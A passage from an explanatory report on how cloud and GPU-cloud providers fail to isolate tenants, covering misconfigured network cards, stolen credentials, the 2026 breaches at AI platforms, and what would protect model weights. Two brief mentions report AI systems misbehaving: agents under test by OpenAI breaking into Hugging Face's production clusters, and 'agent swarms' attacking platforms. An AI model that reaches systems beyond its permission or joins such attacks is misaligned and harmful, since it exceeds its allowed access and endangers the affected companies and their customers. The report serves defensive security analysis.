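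InfiniBand is hard to secure even for a large company. When Oracle prepared its own service, it found little detailed public guidance and had to work out much of the design with its hardware supplier. It learned, for example, that a tenant with root can change the hardware number that the network uses to assign partitions, and so could pose as a machine in someone else's partition. Oracle now records every device's number at the factory and gives the subnet manager a map of the whole network. If a number appears in the wrong place, the manager shuts off that connection. Oracle also gives each device its own management key and changes it daily.

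A small provider hurrying to deliver machines may do none of this. NVIDIA acknowledges that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized" because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet, the more common network type. The company now offers ready-made security profiles that let a provider turn on the main protections together.

### The computer inside the network card

NVIDIA's BlueField cards, which many GPU clouds use to connect servers to storage and the internet, contain a small computer with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Providers use it to run their firewalls and enforce the rules that keep tenants' traffic apart. AWS's Nitro Cards do a similar job.

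The cards' most secure mode is off by default, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField Modes of Operation*. In the default mode, an administrator of the server can reach the card's computer through an internal link called RShim and even install a new operating system on it. This is convenient for a company that runs its own servers, but on rented bare metal the administrator is the tenant, whom the provider has to treat as a possible attacker. The cards also have a zero-trust mode, which the provider has to turn on. NVIDIA says this mode disables the link and restricts changes to the card's firmware from the server.

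Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this weakness and found the link on at least one host. They do not report using it to enter the card. A hostile tenant who used it to enter the card might have been able to switch off the firewall or change the rules for their own traffic. Whether they could then have reached other tenants depends on the provider's other defenses, such as filters in its switches.

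Changes to the card can also outlast the tenant who made them, because reinstalling a server's operating system replaces what is on its disk but not the software on the card. Suppose an attacker rents a server, installs altered software on its card and gives the server back. The provider reinstalls the operating system and rents the server to a laboratory, which sends its checkpoints to storage through the altered card. If the laboratory has not encrypted them, the card could copy them. Nanos and colleagues did not carry out such an attack, but the way the cards work makes it possible.

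### Machines that pass from one tenant to the next

Some providers do not even reinstall a server before giving it to a new tenant, as was the case on the cluster with vCluster. The previous tenant's private data may still be on the machine, and the new tenant may inherit malicious software.

NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* requires AI cloud providers to erase all data drives between tenants, wipe memory, including GPU memory, and reset the BIOS, the software that starts the server. It does not name network cards, although the requirement to wipe "any persistent or volatile memory" presumably includes them. Nanos and colleagues explicitly advise providers to reinstall the network cards' operating system and firmware as well.

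CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, shows that a GPU cloud can do better. The November 2025 review *CoreWeave*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reports that the company never runs several customers on the same machine and restarts each machine from a clean system before the next tenant gets it. The company also blocks connections between a server's operating system and its management computer. The review appears to rely partly on CoreWeave's own description of its security. CoreWeave could charge roughly 10–15% more than its direct competitors at the time, so customers who want the cheapest GPUs may get weaker protection.

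### How much the test proves

According to its title, most neoclouds are bad at security, but the article gives no count of how many of the 25 providers had a cross-tenant flaw. The most serious cases each concern one provider, and the only count for NVIDIAScape is "multiple". The summary also mentions breakouts from virtual machines, but none of the detailed cases includes one. The test shows that several providers had elementary failures in 2026, but it doesn't establish how likely a developer is to find them at another provider.

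The sample was not random either. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), the full ratings published in September, counts 323 providers in the market. Those that offered a cluster for testing probably expected to do well, so the rest may be worse. But at least one provider handed over an unfinished cluster, which may have been less secure than what its paying customers received.

SemiAnalysis didn't name the providers in the worst cases, so developers can't use those cases to decide which providers to avoid, and outsiders can't ask the providers to respond.

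SemiAnalysis also stands to gain from attention. It sells research subscriptions and consulting, and it says that its gold-tier providers can charge more. SemiAnalysis stated in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) that its clients' payments had no connection to the ratings. When providers responded slowly or with hostility to the security findings, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors. That may have sped up repairs, but it also shows how much pressure a ratings company can apply.

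The individual findings are still good evidence, because a flaw that a provider has reproduced and fixed is probably real. The testers worked on real clusters, gave the providers instructions for reproducing each flaw, and either checked the fix or got written confirmation of it before publishing. No provider exceeded the 90-day deadline.

Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* argues that the network should enforce isolation because providers will eventually make a mistake on the servers. It dismisses virtual machines as unsuitable for GPU clusters, yet a virtual machine was the next barrier wherever NVIDIAScape worked. The InfiniBand faults were mistakes in the network itself. To address such mistakes, Hedgehog proposes generating the network settings automatically with software it sells.

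Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, makes a similar complaint in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026). He says some "top" neoclouds lack a basic understanding of tenant isolation, and that of the several he evaluated, he trusted only one with customers' workloads. This is a buyer's opinion without technical details, and Databricks is a customer of the neocloud Nebius.

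Developers can look for some of these faults themselves. SemiAnalysis offers a free program that compares the software on a rented machine with the oldest safe versions. A tenant with root can also check whether the link to the network card exists and which InfiniBand partitions the machine belongs to. But these checks can't show who else holds a login key or what the previous tenant did to the card, because the tenant can't see either from inside the machine.

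Attackers can run the same checks. Three months after the field test appeared, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Monday* that neoclouds and companies that serve models were becoming targets.

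## Intrusions by real attackers

Criminals and spies have also exploited providers' security failures to attack customers. In the known cases, they usually started with a stolen credential and did not need to escape from a container or virtual machine.

### Storm-0558: a signing key that opened other organisations' mail

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read mail in Microsoft's cloud that belonged to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated the case, linked the group to the Chinese government. According to the Board's 2024 report, the victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

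When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token, and the mail service accepts whoever presents it. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could forge tokens and skip the login. Strong passwords and second login factors therefore gave the victims no protection.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses, and should have retired it long before the attack. Staff replaced these keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. No automatic system replaced the keys after that or warned anyone that a key was too old.

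A consumer key should not have worked on a government department's accounts, but it did because the mail service checked only that a Microsoft key had signed the token, not whether that key was valid for organisations' accounts. The Board concluded that the key, combined with this flaw, could have opened practically any organisation's Exchange Online mailbox in the world. A similar missing check caused the Entra ID flaw that Mollema found two years later.

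The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, when a rule its security staff had written flagged an unusual program opening mail. The department told Microsoft the next day. The rule depended on detailed logs that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive licences, so a victim on a cheaper plan could not have run the same check. Microsoft later made more of these logs available to customers on standard licences. Its own monitoring had missed both the theft of the key and the forged tokens, although the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

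Nobody has established how the key left Microsoft. In September 2023 the company suggested that the key had leaked in a server crash dump. It corrected this in March 2024, admitting that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The Board criticised Microsoft for taking months to correct the mistake, and judged that the company could have prevented the intrusion.

The Storm-0558 intrusion is much better documented publicly than most because the Cyber Safety Review Board questioned Microsoft, victims and rival cloud providers. Most of what is publicly known about the more recent attacks on AI platforms comes from the companies' own statements.

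### Nine AI platforms in one month

AI platforms had several serious intrusions in 2026. Braintrust, which stores customers' keys for AI services, asked them to replace those keys after a breach. SecurityWeek reported that the breach affected at least one customer and that three others had noticed suspicious jumps in their AI usage. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face's production clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

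In October at least nine AI developer platforms, which are services where programmers build or run AI applications, disclosed intrusions. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, compared the disclosures for Wiz at the end of the month:

| Platform | Date in October | Cause, as far as known | Reported details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 | Misused credentials | Attackers reached keys that customers had stored |
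| Andromeda | 9 | None given | The company called it part of an "industry-wide attack" |
| Zeabur | 14 | Misused credentials | The company is closing because of the incident |
| Lightning AI | 15 | Misused credentials | An earlier attack on its published software had also affected the company |
| OpenCode | 16–17 | A "legacy system" | Some users reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars |
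| Railway | 20 | Extra privileges gained in its build system | Social media users alleged a cryptocurrency theft of about $371,000 |
| Warp | 23 | A supplier | The breach exposed AI agents' logs and data about users' activity |
| CommandCode | 28 | None given | The company blamed an attempt at distillation |
| Northflank | 30 | None given | No details |

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. Imitating a commercial model this way takes many answers, which attackers can get by using stolen accounts and leaving the owners to pay.

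In early November, Read and McCarthy added three more incidents, at Trigger.dev, Chainstack and NVIDIA-owned Brev. The Brev intrusion lasted 16 days and may have exposed keys for logging in to customers' virtual machines, according to a Tom's Hardware report they link to. An attacker with such a key could log in to a tenant's machine directly, regardless of the hypervisor isolating it from other tenants.

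No single flaw or shared supplier connects the October incidents. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents attacking at once. That may explain why so many companies had trouble in the same few weeks, but it is little help in identifying which weakness let the attackers in.

Railway's case looks most like the isolation failures that researchers had demonstrated. Railway attributed the first access to "privilege escalation in our build infrastructure", and build systems at Hugging Face and Smithery had also held more privileges than they needed. Railway had a cross-tenant flaw if the attacker started from an ordinary customer's build, but its description could also fit an attacker who was already inside its systems.

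The attackers were looking for customers' environment variables. Customers often use these settings to store API keys, the secrets that a program uses to access other services. For example, a shop's chatbot may need one key for a language model and another for the shop's database. A platform that runs thousands of such programs collects thousands of keys to systems it doesn't own. In 2024, Wiz's researchers could also read the keys that customers had stored in SAP AI Core.

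Keys to AI models are now easy to sell. In LLMjacking, criminals steal access to language models and resell it, and the victim pays for the use. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google and its security company Mandiant had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

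### How quickly the thieves tried the keys

Wiz was able to track two stolen keys that belonged to large organisations. Both had previously been used heavily from the systems of one of the breached platforms, which Read and McCarthy do not name. Someone tried the keys within 30 minutes of when the platform says the attacker reached its credentials.

The test was a single request to a model through AWS's Bedrock service, part of a one-minute sweep that tried stolen keys from several organisations. The thieves first tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then Opus 5.5, which worked. For the next few days they sent only 14 to 120 requests a day with each key, apparently to check that it was still valid. A customer could easily have overlooked so little traffic among its normal use.

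Four days after the first test, a program used one of the keys to try a long list of models from different makers and find out which ones the key gave access to. A few hours later, another program began sending requests in bulk. The thieves made about 800,000 requests over thirty hours, and about 90% succeeded. AWS's traffic limits stopped only about 6%, because the customer's settings allowed AWS to spread requests over many regions.

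AWS's account boundary worked as designed throughout. The key was valid, so AWS had no reason to suspect the person using it. The weakness was the copy of the key that the customer had left with another company.

The first test of the key also came too soon for a warning to prevent it. A platform has to notice the intrusion, identify the affected customers and write to them, and those customers then have to replace their keys without breaking their own products. They are unlikely to finish all of that in half an hour. A warning could still have prevented most of the cost here, because the bulk use began days later, but it would have come too late to stop someone who immediately used the key to copy a file.

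### Fireworks AI: stolen credentials, then a supplier's breach

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train and evaluate their own. On 6 October 2026, the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder used them to access the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These jobs test how well a model performs, and their variables contained API keys and other secrets. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first got the credentials.

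In its first bulletin, the company said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the prompts and answers sent to and from a running model). It hired Unit 42, the investigations team of Palo Alto Networks, and on 9 November published a much less reassuring update.

By then a second breach had happened. Fireworks rented machines for research and development from another cloud provider, which had a security incident on 23 October. The next day the intruder got into Fireworks' development machines through the provider. Greig quotes Fireworks as saying that the intruder then ran "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact". None of the published accounts names the provider.

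Fireworks noticed the second intrusion on the day it happened, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's updated bulletin. The company had seen no further successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

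It is unclear why development machines gave access to customers' data. The data may have been on the machines, perhaps because engineers were using it to investigate faults, or the machines may have held credentials for the systems that stored it. Either way, Fireworks' customers depended on a second cloud provider that they had not chosen and whose security they could not inspect.

Fireworks links the attacks to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. Claims Journal attributes only the early October breach to this group and says the company gave no information about who was behind the later one. The bulletin calls the second intruder "the unauthorized third party", which suggests that Fireworks thinks it was the same group.

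The company revoked credentials, removed privileges that staff and services did not need, and separated affected systems from the rest of its network. 杨 adds that the company temporarily disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for some services, and moved training jobs in its Fireworks Lab product to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection.

### Customers' unfinished models

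The data exposed in the Fireworks breach included model weights. According to the 9 November bulletin quoted in Claims Journal, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. David and 杨 both describe the "incomplete models" as incomplete or unfinished model weights. This is the only one of these intrusions in which attackers are known to have reached weights belonging to a provider's customers.

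"Incomplete" could mean that the attacker reached checkpoints from unfinished training runs, or that the attacker reached only some of the files that make up a model. A late checkpoint can work almost as well as the final model, so losing one could be nearly as serious as losing the final model. A model with large parts missing doesn't run, though the parts could still reveal something about how its owner built it. 杨's wording fits unfinished training better, but Bloomberg's quotation fits either reading.

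The published accounts don't say how many customers had weights exposed or how good the models were. Fireworks specialises in open models, so the weights were probably adapted versions of models that anyone can download. An adapted model can still be valuable to its owner, since it may reflect expensive training on private data, but its exposure would be a far smaller loss than that of a frontier model held only by its developer.

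Claims Journal attributes the exposure of the weights to the early October breach, whereas 杨 lists the data for the two breaches together. If the weights were exposed in early October, the first bulletin's assurance about customers' models was already wrong when Fireworks published it.

There is no sign that the attackers were after the weights. They sold access to models, and API keys were more useful for that. But they had reached the place where customers' unfinished models were stored, and an attacker with other aims could have targeted those models first.

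### What Fireworks' customers disclosed

Uber had built a cloud environment where Fireworks could work with Uber's data. On 7 October an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials for that environment to read drivers' licence data, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Fireworks had begun to contain the intrusion on 6 October, according to the timeline David assembled, but it did not tell Uber until 9 October. Uber then cut the connections.

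Cursor, which makes a programming tool with AI agents, describes a longer attack chain in *An update on our recent security incident*. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket, and the attacker obtained it and copied data from the bucket. The key was read-only, which should have limited the damage to the data itself.

The bucket held records, mostly from 2025, of coding agents' work for users who had not turned on Cursor's privacy mode. Some of the records contained passwords and keys that Cursor had failed to remove. Starting with those, the attacker got into other online services that Cursor used, and from there into archived source code, customer support messages and more credentials. One of these credentials let the attacker put altered copies of a popular extension, Anthropic's Claude Code, on the server that delivered extensions to Cursor's users.

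The altered copies were available for about 11 hours on 29 October, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. The original key could read only one bucket, but that bucket contained other keys, so the attacker could run code on the computers of people who had no relationship with Fireworks. Cursor found no sign that the attacker had reached its production systems or the signing keys for its own software. It blocked the last attempt it saw, on 1 November.

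Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, learned of its exposure in stages. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | Fireworks reported that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data |
| 3 | Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 | Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks |
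| 6 | Fireworks warned that attackers might have accessed customers' data |
| 8 | Fireworks confirmed which data the breach had exposed |
| 9 | Notion contacted the affected customers |

The data included conversations with Notion's AI assistant from fewer than 1% of customer workspaces. Most of the conversations had no label showing who wrote them. Notion acted quickly after the first warning and deleted its data on 4 November, but this could not remove the copies the attacker already had.

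Fireworks says that its inference service keeps no data by default, and it found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from it, but Notion's conversations still leaked. Notion had used Fireworks to run open models in its product, and had also sent conversations there to be sorted into categories for a feature that showed customers how they used AI. Fireworks presumably stored these conversations as a dataset. A promise not to keep data is therefore useful only to customers who know which of the provider's products it covers.

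Each of the three companies traces its incident to Fireworks, and the dates are consistent with a single intrusion. David points out, though, that none of the public statements confirms that one intrusion caused all three incidents.

### Why the account boundary did not help

An account boundary holds only if the provider's software refuses requests from people without permission. In these cases the software found a valid permission and granted the request:

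| Case | Credential that the attacker used | What it opened | Why the check succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 | A Microsoft signing key | Mailboxes of Microsoft's customers | The forged tokens had a genuine Microsoft signature |
| Fireworks, 6 October | Fireworks' internal credentials | Secrets in customers' accounts at Fireworks | Fireworks' own systems had access to those accounts |
| Uber | Credentials that Fireworks held | A cloud environment built by Uber | Uber had given Fireworks access |
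| Cursor | A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Cursor's storage bucket | Cursor had given Fireworks access |
| The two keys that Wiz followed | Keys that customers had stored with a platform | AI models in the customers' AWS accounts | AWS took the holder for the customer |

Only the mail service in the Storm-0558 case clearly made an error in its check, when it accepted a consumer key for organisations' accounts. The other services appear to have followed their rules correctly but given access to the wrong person.

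A stolen provider credential can give an attacker the same access as a cross-tenant flaw. In CosmosEscape, researchers had to get out of a query sandbox before they could reach the master key. A thief who had instead found that key on an engineer's laptop could have opened the same databases without going through the sandbox.

Customers usually can't tell how much a provider's credentials can access. Fireworks says that the intruder reached a limited number of accounts, but this may be because the credentials had limited rights, because Fireworks responded quickly, or because the intruder chose to target only those accounts. If Fireworks had responded more slowly, other customers would have been safe only if the credentials' rights were limited.

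Uber and Cursor could partly protect themselves. They had chosen to give a supplier access to their accounts, so they could also limit how much they shared and where the supplier's key would work from. Cursor has since restricted more of its suppliers' credentials to particular networks, where possible. A customer that had uploaded a model to Fireworks could not protect it this way, because Fireworks controlled all access to the model.

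Most of the intrusions with a known cause began with credentials. NHN Cloud reported an exception, in which an attacker used GPU driver flaws to break into containers. Isolation flaws may also have played a part in some of the cases that companies attribute to misused credentials, because companies often don't explain how the attacker got the credentials. At Paperspace, for example, researchers escaped from a container and found powerful cluster credentials on the node. If a criminal had done the same, the company's logs might have shown mainly the later use of those credentials, and its first bulletin could have reported a credential theft in good faith.

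## What the public record counts and what it misses

The public record of cross-tenant flaws consists almost entirely of successful break-ins, so it doesn't show how often the boundary between tenants fails. Measuring that would require testing a known number of services in the same way and reporting how many passed. If researchers break into five of the ten services they test at one provider and five of the hundred they test at another, both providers end up with five published flaws, although the first failed half its tests and the second only 5%.

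Researchers seldom publish their failed attempts, so outsiders can't work out what percentage of attempts succeed against any provider. Nanos and colleagues came closest by testing 25 GPU clouds, but they did not count how many failed.

### A catalogue of providers' mistakes

The main public list of provider-side flaws is the Open Cloud Vulnerability and Security Issue Database. It began as a list of cloud providers' mistakes kept by Scott Piper, an AWS security expert. According to The Stack, Piper and two Wiz employees turned the list into a shared database in 2022, and Wiz sponsors it. Anyone can propose an entry, with public references and an estimated severity, for the maintainers to review. Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database* explains that flaws in cloud services "tend to fall between the cracks" because they don't fit the usual division of security work between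 provider and customer. It adds that providers rarely give such flaws public identifiers and that the industry has no agreed way to rate them.

The database began with about 70 entries, as SoS-VO's *New Vulnerability Database Catalogs Cloud Security Issues* reported, and had nearly 200 by November 2024. A breakdown by provider is older. CirriusTech's *How CSPs are failing at shared responsibility*, a post on a personal blog, counted the entries in about 2023:

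| Entries in the database | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66 | 46 | 23 |
| Critical | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Low severity or unrated | 34 | 7 | 3 |
| Mentioning cross-tenant access | 3 | 9 | 2 |

AWS had the most entries on the list, but about half were minor or unrated. CirriusTech concluded that Microsoft was the worst offender. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the analysis took only a couple of hours and the list depends on where researchers had looked.

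### Numbers for flaws that customers can't patch

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system gives publicly known flaws ID numbers so that everyone can refer to them the same way. Software companies usually number the flaws in their own products. Each company defines which kinds of flaw it will number, subject to approval, under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*.

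For years, cloud providers left flaws they could repair on their own servers out of the public CVE record. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (27 June 2024) explains that customers who had nothing to install were thought to need no further information. In the same announcement, Microsoft promised to assign CVE numbers to critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act. Google Cloud made the same promise that November, and AWS also assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its cloud, according to Kovacs in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

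The CVE rules recommend, but do not require, a number for any flaw that could cause significant harm. CosmosEscape reportedly has none, so a count of Azure's flaws by CVE number omits one of the worst, which exposed every Cosmos DB account. Yet in May 2026, while the CosmosEscape repair was still under way, Microsoft assigned CVE numbers to two critical flaws in another managed database, Azure Managed Instance for Apache Cassandra, according to CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026).

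Google's bulletins show how much a publication policy can change the count. Google Cloud published 42 bulletins from 20 February to 7 August 2026. Four of them describe numbered flaws that crossed between customers: VertexSquat, leaked request logs in App Engine, exposed source code in Firebase Studio, and a way to take over code repositories in BigQuery and two other services. A fifth flaw, without a number, let an attacker recreate another customer's old storage bucket and receive that customer's logs. Two more could have let a virtual machine escape to its host.

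CirriusTech had found only two cross-tenant flaws at Google in several years of entries. Google now publishes flaws that it might once have fixed without telling anyone, and more people are looking for them, so its isolation has probably not worsened as much as a higher count would suggest. Publication can still be slow. On 11 December 2025, Google Cloud fixed a flaw in its Integration Connectors service that let an attacker take over a project, but it didn't publish the bulletin until around September 2026.

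Microsoft's figures are also hard to interpret. BeyondTrust's *Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report 2026* (2026) shows that flaws across all the company's products fell from 1,360 in 2024 to 1,273 in 2025. The security company Aviatrix reports that critical flaws in Azure and the business software Dynamics 365 rose from 4 to 37 over the same period. Microsoft's numbering policy covered only half of 2024, which could explain a doubling, but not a ninefold rise unless the company was slow to apply the policy at first. The rest of the increase could come from closer scrutiny, weaker security or both.

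### How long the repairs took

The table gives the main dates for six cross-tenant flaws, with the time since the report in brackets.

| Flaw | Reported | First block | Full repair | Published | Exploitation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB | 12 August 2021 | By 14 August 2021 (2 days) | No date published | 26 August 2021 (14 days) | None |
| Replicate | January 2024 | 2 February 2024 (under 5 weeks) | 20 February 2024 (under 8 weeks) | May 2024 (about 4 months) | None |
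| SAP AI Core | 25 January 2024 | 16 February 2024 (22 days) | 15 May 2024 (111 days) | July 2024 (about 6 months) | None |
| Entra ID | 14 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 (3 days) | 17 July 2025 (3 days) | September 2025 (about 2 months) | None |
| CosmosEscape | 20 November 2025 | 22 November 2025 (2 days) | July 2026 (about 8 months) | 30 July 2026 (252 days) | None |
| Vertex AI model upload | 5 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 (26 days) | 15 April 2026 (41 days) | June 2026 (about 3 months) | None |

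Where the exact dates are public, the first block took between 2 and 26 days. Microsoft was the fastest, with three blocks in three days or less. Full repairs took between three days and about eight months.

Customers are exposed from the day a provider introduces a flaw, however, and that date is usually missing from the public record. The Vertex AI Workbench flaw is an exception. It was open from 21 July 2025 to 30 January 2026, for 125 days before Tenable reported it and 68 days afterwards. Counting only from the date of the report would miss almost two-thirds of the exposure.

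CirriusTech reproduces 37 database entries with high or critical severity, and only three give a starting date. The one for ChaosDB lists the flaw as exploitable from 2017, although Cosmos DB did not get notebooks until 2019.

Honest researchers found and reported all six flaws in the table, which may make these flaws unusual. The table can't include flaws that a provider found and fixed quietly, or flaws that an attacker is still keeping secret.

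### Who looks, and where

The same few security companies recur throughout the public record. In a run of five Azure flaws from 2021 and 2022 on a public Ecosyste.ms list, Wiz found three, and Palo Alto Networks and Orca Security found one each. Often the individual researchers are the same too. Ohfeld and Tzadik found ChaosDB, took part in the break-ins to AI hosting platforms and were on the team behind CosmosEscape. When a team like this moves from databases to AI platforms, the number of known flaws in AI platforms rises, even if the platforms are no less secure than before.

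Rewards also influence where researchers look. Shortly before November 2024, Google announced a separate reward programme for its cloud, paying up to $100,000. GatewayToHeaven, L1TF Reloaded and VertexSquat all became public after that. AWS and Oracle publish rules for testers, but Nanos and colleagues complain that the two companies "have decided to cheap out" on rewards. Researchers who hope to be paid have less reason to spend months on their clouds, so a short list of AWS flaws is weaker evidence of good isolation than it appears.

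Some finders have a product to sell, and Wiz now also belongs to a cloud provider. Google (2026) completed its purchase of Wiz on 11 March 2026, a year after announcing it, and made the company part of Google Cloud. Wiz reported CosmosEscape to Microsoft while the sale was pending and published it after becoming part of a competitor. Comparisons between providers call for care because Wiz now has more to gain from publicising Microsoft's failures than Google's.

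The public record can still support a minimum rate. CirriusTech counted 14 cross-tenant entries for the three largest clouds in seven or eight years, or about two a year. Google alone published five such flaws in less than six months of 2026, not counting the two hypervisor flaws. Cross-tenant flaws therefore occur regularly, even at companies with large security teams. These figures are not enough to calculate how likely a particular service is to have one today, or how likely an attacker is to use it against a particular customer.

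### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

Nobody reported finding an attack through any of the six flaws in the table. That is more reassuring if a search was likely to find one. Suppose the chance that someone used a flaw before it was fixed is 10%. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if a log search would catch nine attacks out of ten, but only to about 8% if it would catch two out of ten.

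A thorough search for CosmosEscape attacks would have needed three kinds of logs:

- Logs from the gateway, to show whether a query had started an unexpected program.
- Logs of every use of the signing key, to separate a thief's requests for primary keys from the gateway's own.
- Logs from the databases, to show connections from unfamiliar addresses, because a thief with a primary key otherwise looks like the customer's own application.

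The logs would also have to go back to the day the flaw first existed, which neither company has made public.

In a statement that Wiz published with its findings, Microsoft said it had reviewed its logs and found no unauthorised activity "outside of the researcher's testing activity". The logs apparently recorded at least some of the researchers' attack, so a similar attack in the same period would probably have left traces too. Microsoft also said that "no customer data was accessed", but a log review can establish that only if the logs are complete.

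Logs are less help against an attack like L1TF Reloaded, which neither Google nor AWS noticed. A company may also delete its logs before it discovers an intruder. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes one espionage group that stayed undetected for at least 18 months and another that kept its access for more than two years. A company that deletes its logs after a year could not have used them to find out how either group got in.

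Similar phrases can mean even less. In May 2026, Microsoft published eight cloud flaws with a code for "unproven exploit", according to Security Point Break (2026). The code describes whether a working attack is known, not what a log search found. After the 16-day intrusion at NVIDIA's Brev, a headline that Read and McCarthy link to reported "no evidence of misuse". That would be true even if the intruder had copied a customer's login key but not yet used it.

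The public catalogue is also a poor guide to whether flaws have been exploited. None of the 37 serious entries in CirriusTech's tables records exploitation, even though one of them is OMIGOD, which the Mirai botnet was exploiting within days of the flaw's publication.

Customers have a better chance of noticing an attacker who enters their own accounts. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an attacker used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company, to enter Qubole customers' AWS accounts and collect files and secrets. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reports that the security company Sentra noticed suspicious activity at several of its own customers and recognised that the incidents were connected. If the data had been in Qubole's own account, the customers would probably have had no logs to check.

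Google's report also suggests why known attacks through cross-tenant flaws are rare. In the second half of 2025, attackers got in through identity problems, such as stolen logins, in 83% of the cloud incidents its investigators handled. Attackers have little need for a cross-tenant flaw while stolen logins work. But investigators only see incidents somebody noticed, so the figure may miss thefts that left traces only on the provider side.

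### AI and the speed of discovery

AI has sharply increased the number of software flaws that people find. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 49,146 new CVE entries from September to November 2026, more than four times the 11,556 in the same months of 2025. Critical flaws rose faster, from 854 to 4,605. Epoch AI links the surge to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Reporting practices also affect the totals. In 2024, for example, Linux's developers began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes.

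In August 2026, Nanos and colleagues found little change in most of the statistics they examined. They looked at software that GPU clouds rely on, including NVIDIA's driver, Kubernetes and Docker. The exceptions were NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, Google's Chrome browser, and organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI. They thought heavier use might explain the increase for NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software better than AI-assisted discovery would.

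Timing explains only part of the difference between the two findings, because the overall monthly total in August 2026 was already three and a half times as high as a year earlier. The choice of software must matter too. Nanos and colleagues also suggested that publication lagged behind discovery because human reviewers were overloaded. The later figures fit that explanation, since the monthly total rose another 40% between August and November.

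None of these totals counts cross-tenant flaws separately. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that the median number of serious flaws per service quadrupled between February and November 2026, but it studied customers' applications, not providers' systems. The evidence on providers' systems consists of individual cases. An early version of Wiz's AI tool Atlas helped with CosmosEscape, but Wiz does not say which steps the tool carried out.

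Wiz again used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the underlying mistakes had been there for decades. Showing that they were exploitable took a chain of steps near the limit of what human researchers could manage.

PHP's source code is public, so anyone can have an AI model read it. A cloud provider's gateway code is usually private, so outsiders have to probe the gateway from a customer account. The provider can search all of its own code with AI, and if it publishes what it fixes, its count of known flaws will rise while its isolation improves. Attackers can also use AI to search the open-source software that many providers share, such as Linux, Kubernetes and NVIDIA's container toolkit.

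The age of the PHP flaws also suggests that years without a break-in are weak evidence that a service is secure. Chrome's developers recently found a sandbox escape that had been in their code for 13 years, and far more people had been able to study Chrome and PHP than any cloud provider's internal systems.

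## What protects weights when the account boundary fails

An attacker might get past a cloud provider's controls and try to copy all of a frontier model's weights, even if the developer has configured its account correctly and none of its passwords has leaked. This section describes what would still protect the weights.

A defence helps here only if it keeps working after the provider's own systems have failed. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, calls a layer of defence independent if it should hold even when attackers have defeated all the others. Many cloud settings aren't independent in this sense. In CosmosEscape, for example, private networking and the protection of database keys depended on the same gateway, so one escape defeated both.

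Encryption can make stored weights useless to a thief, but a running model's weights have to be readable inside the chip.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. For each group it described a security level (SL) that would probably stop them.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it means for a rented cloud | Independent layers |
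|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A standard cloud service is acceptable | No number given |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Standard cloud data centres meet the physical requirements | No number given |
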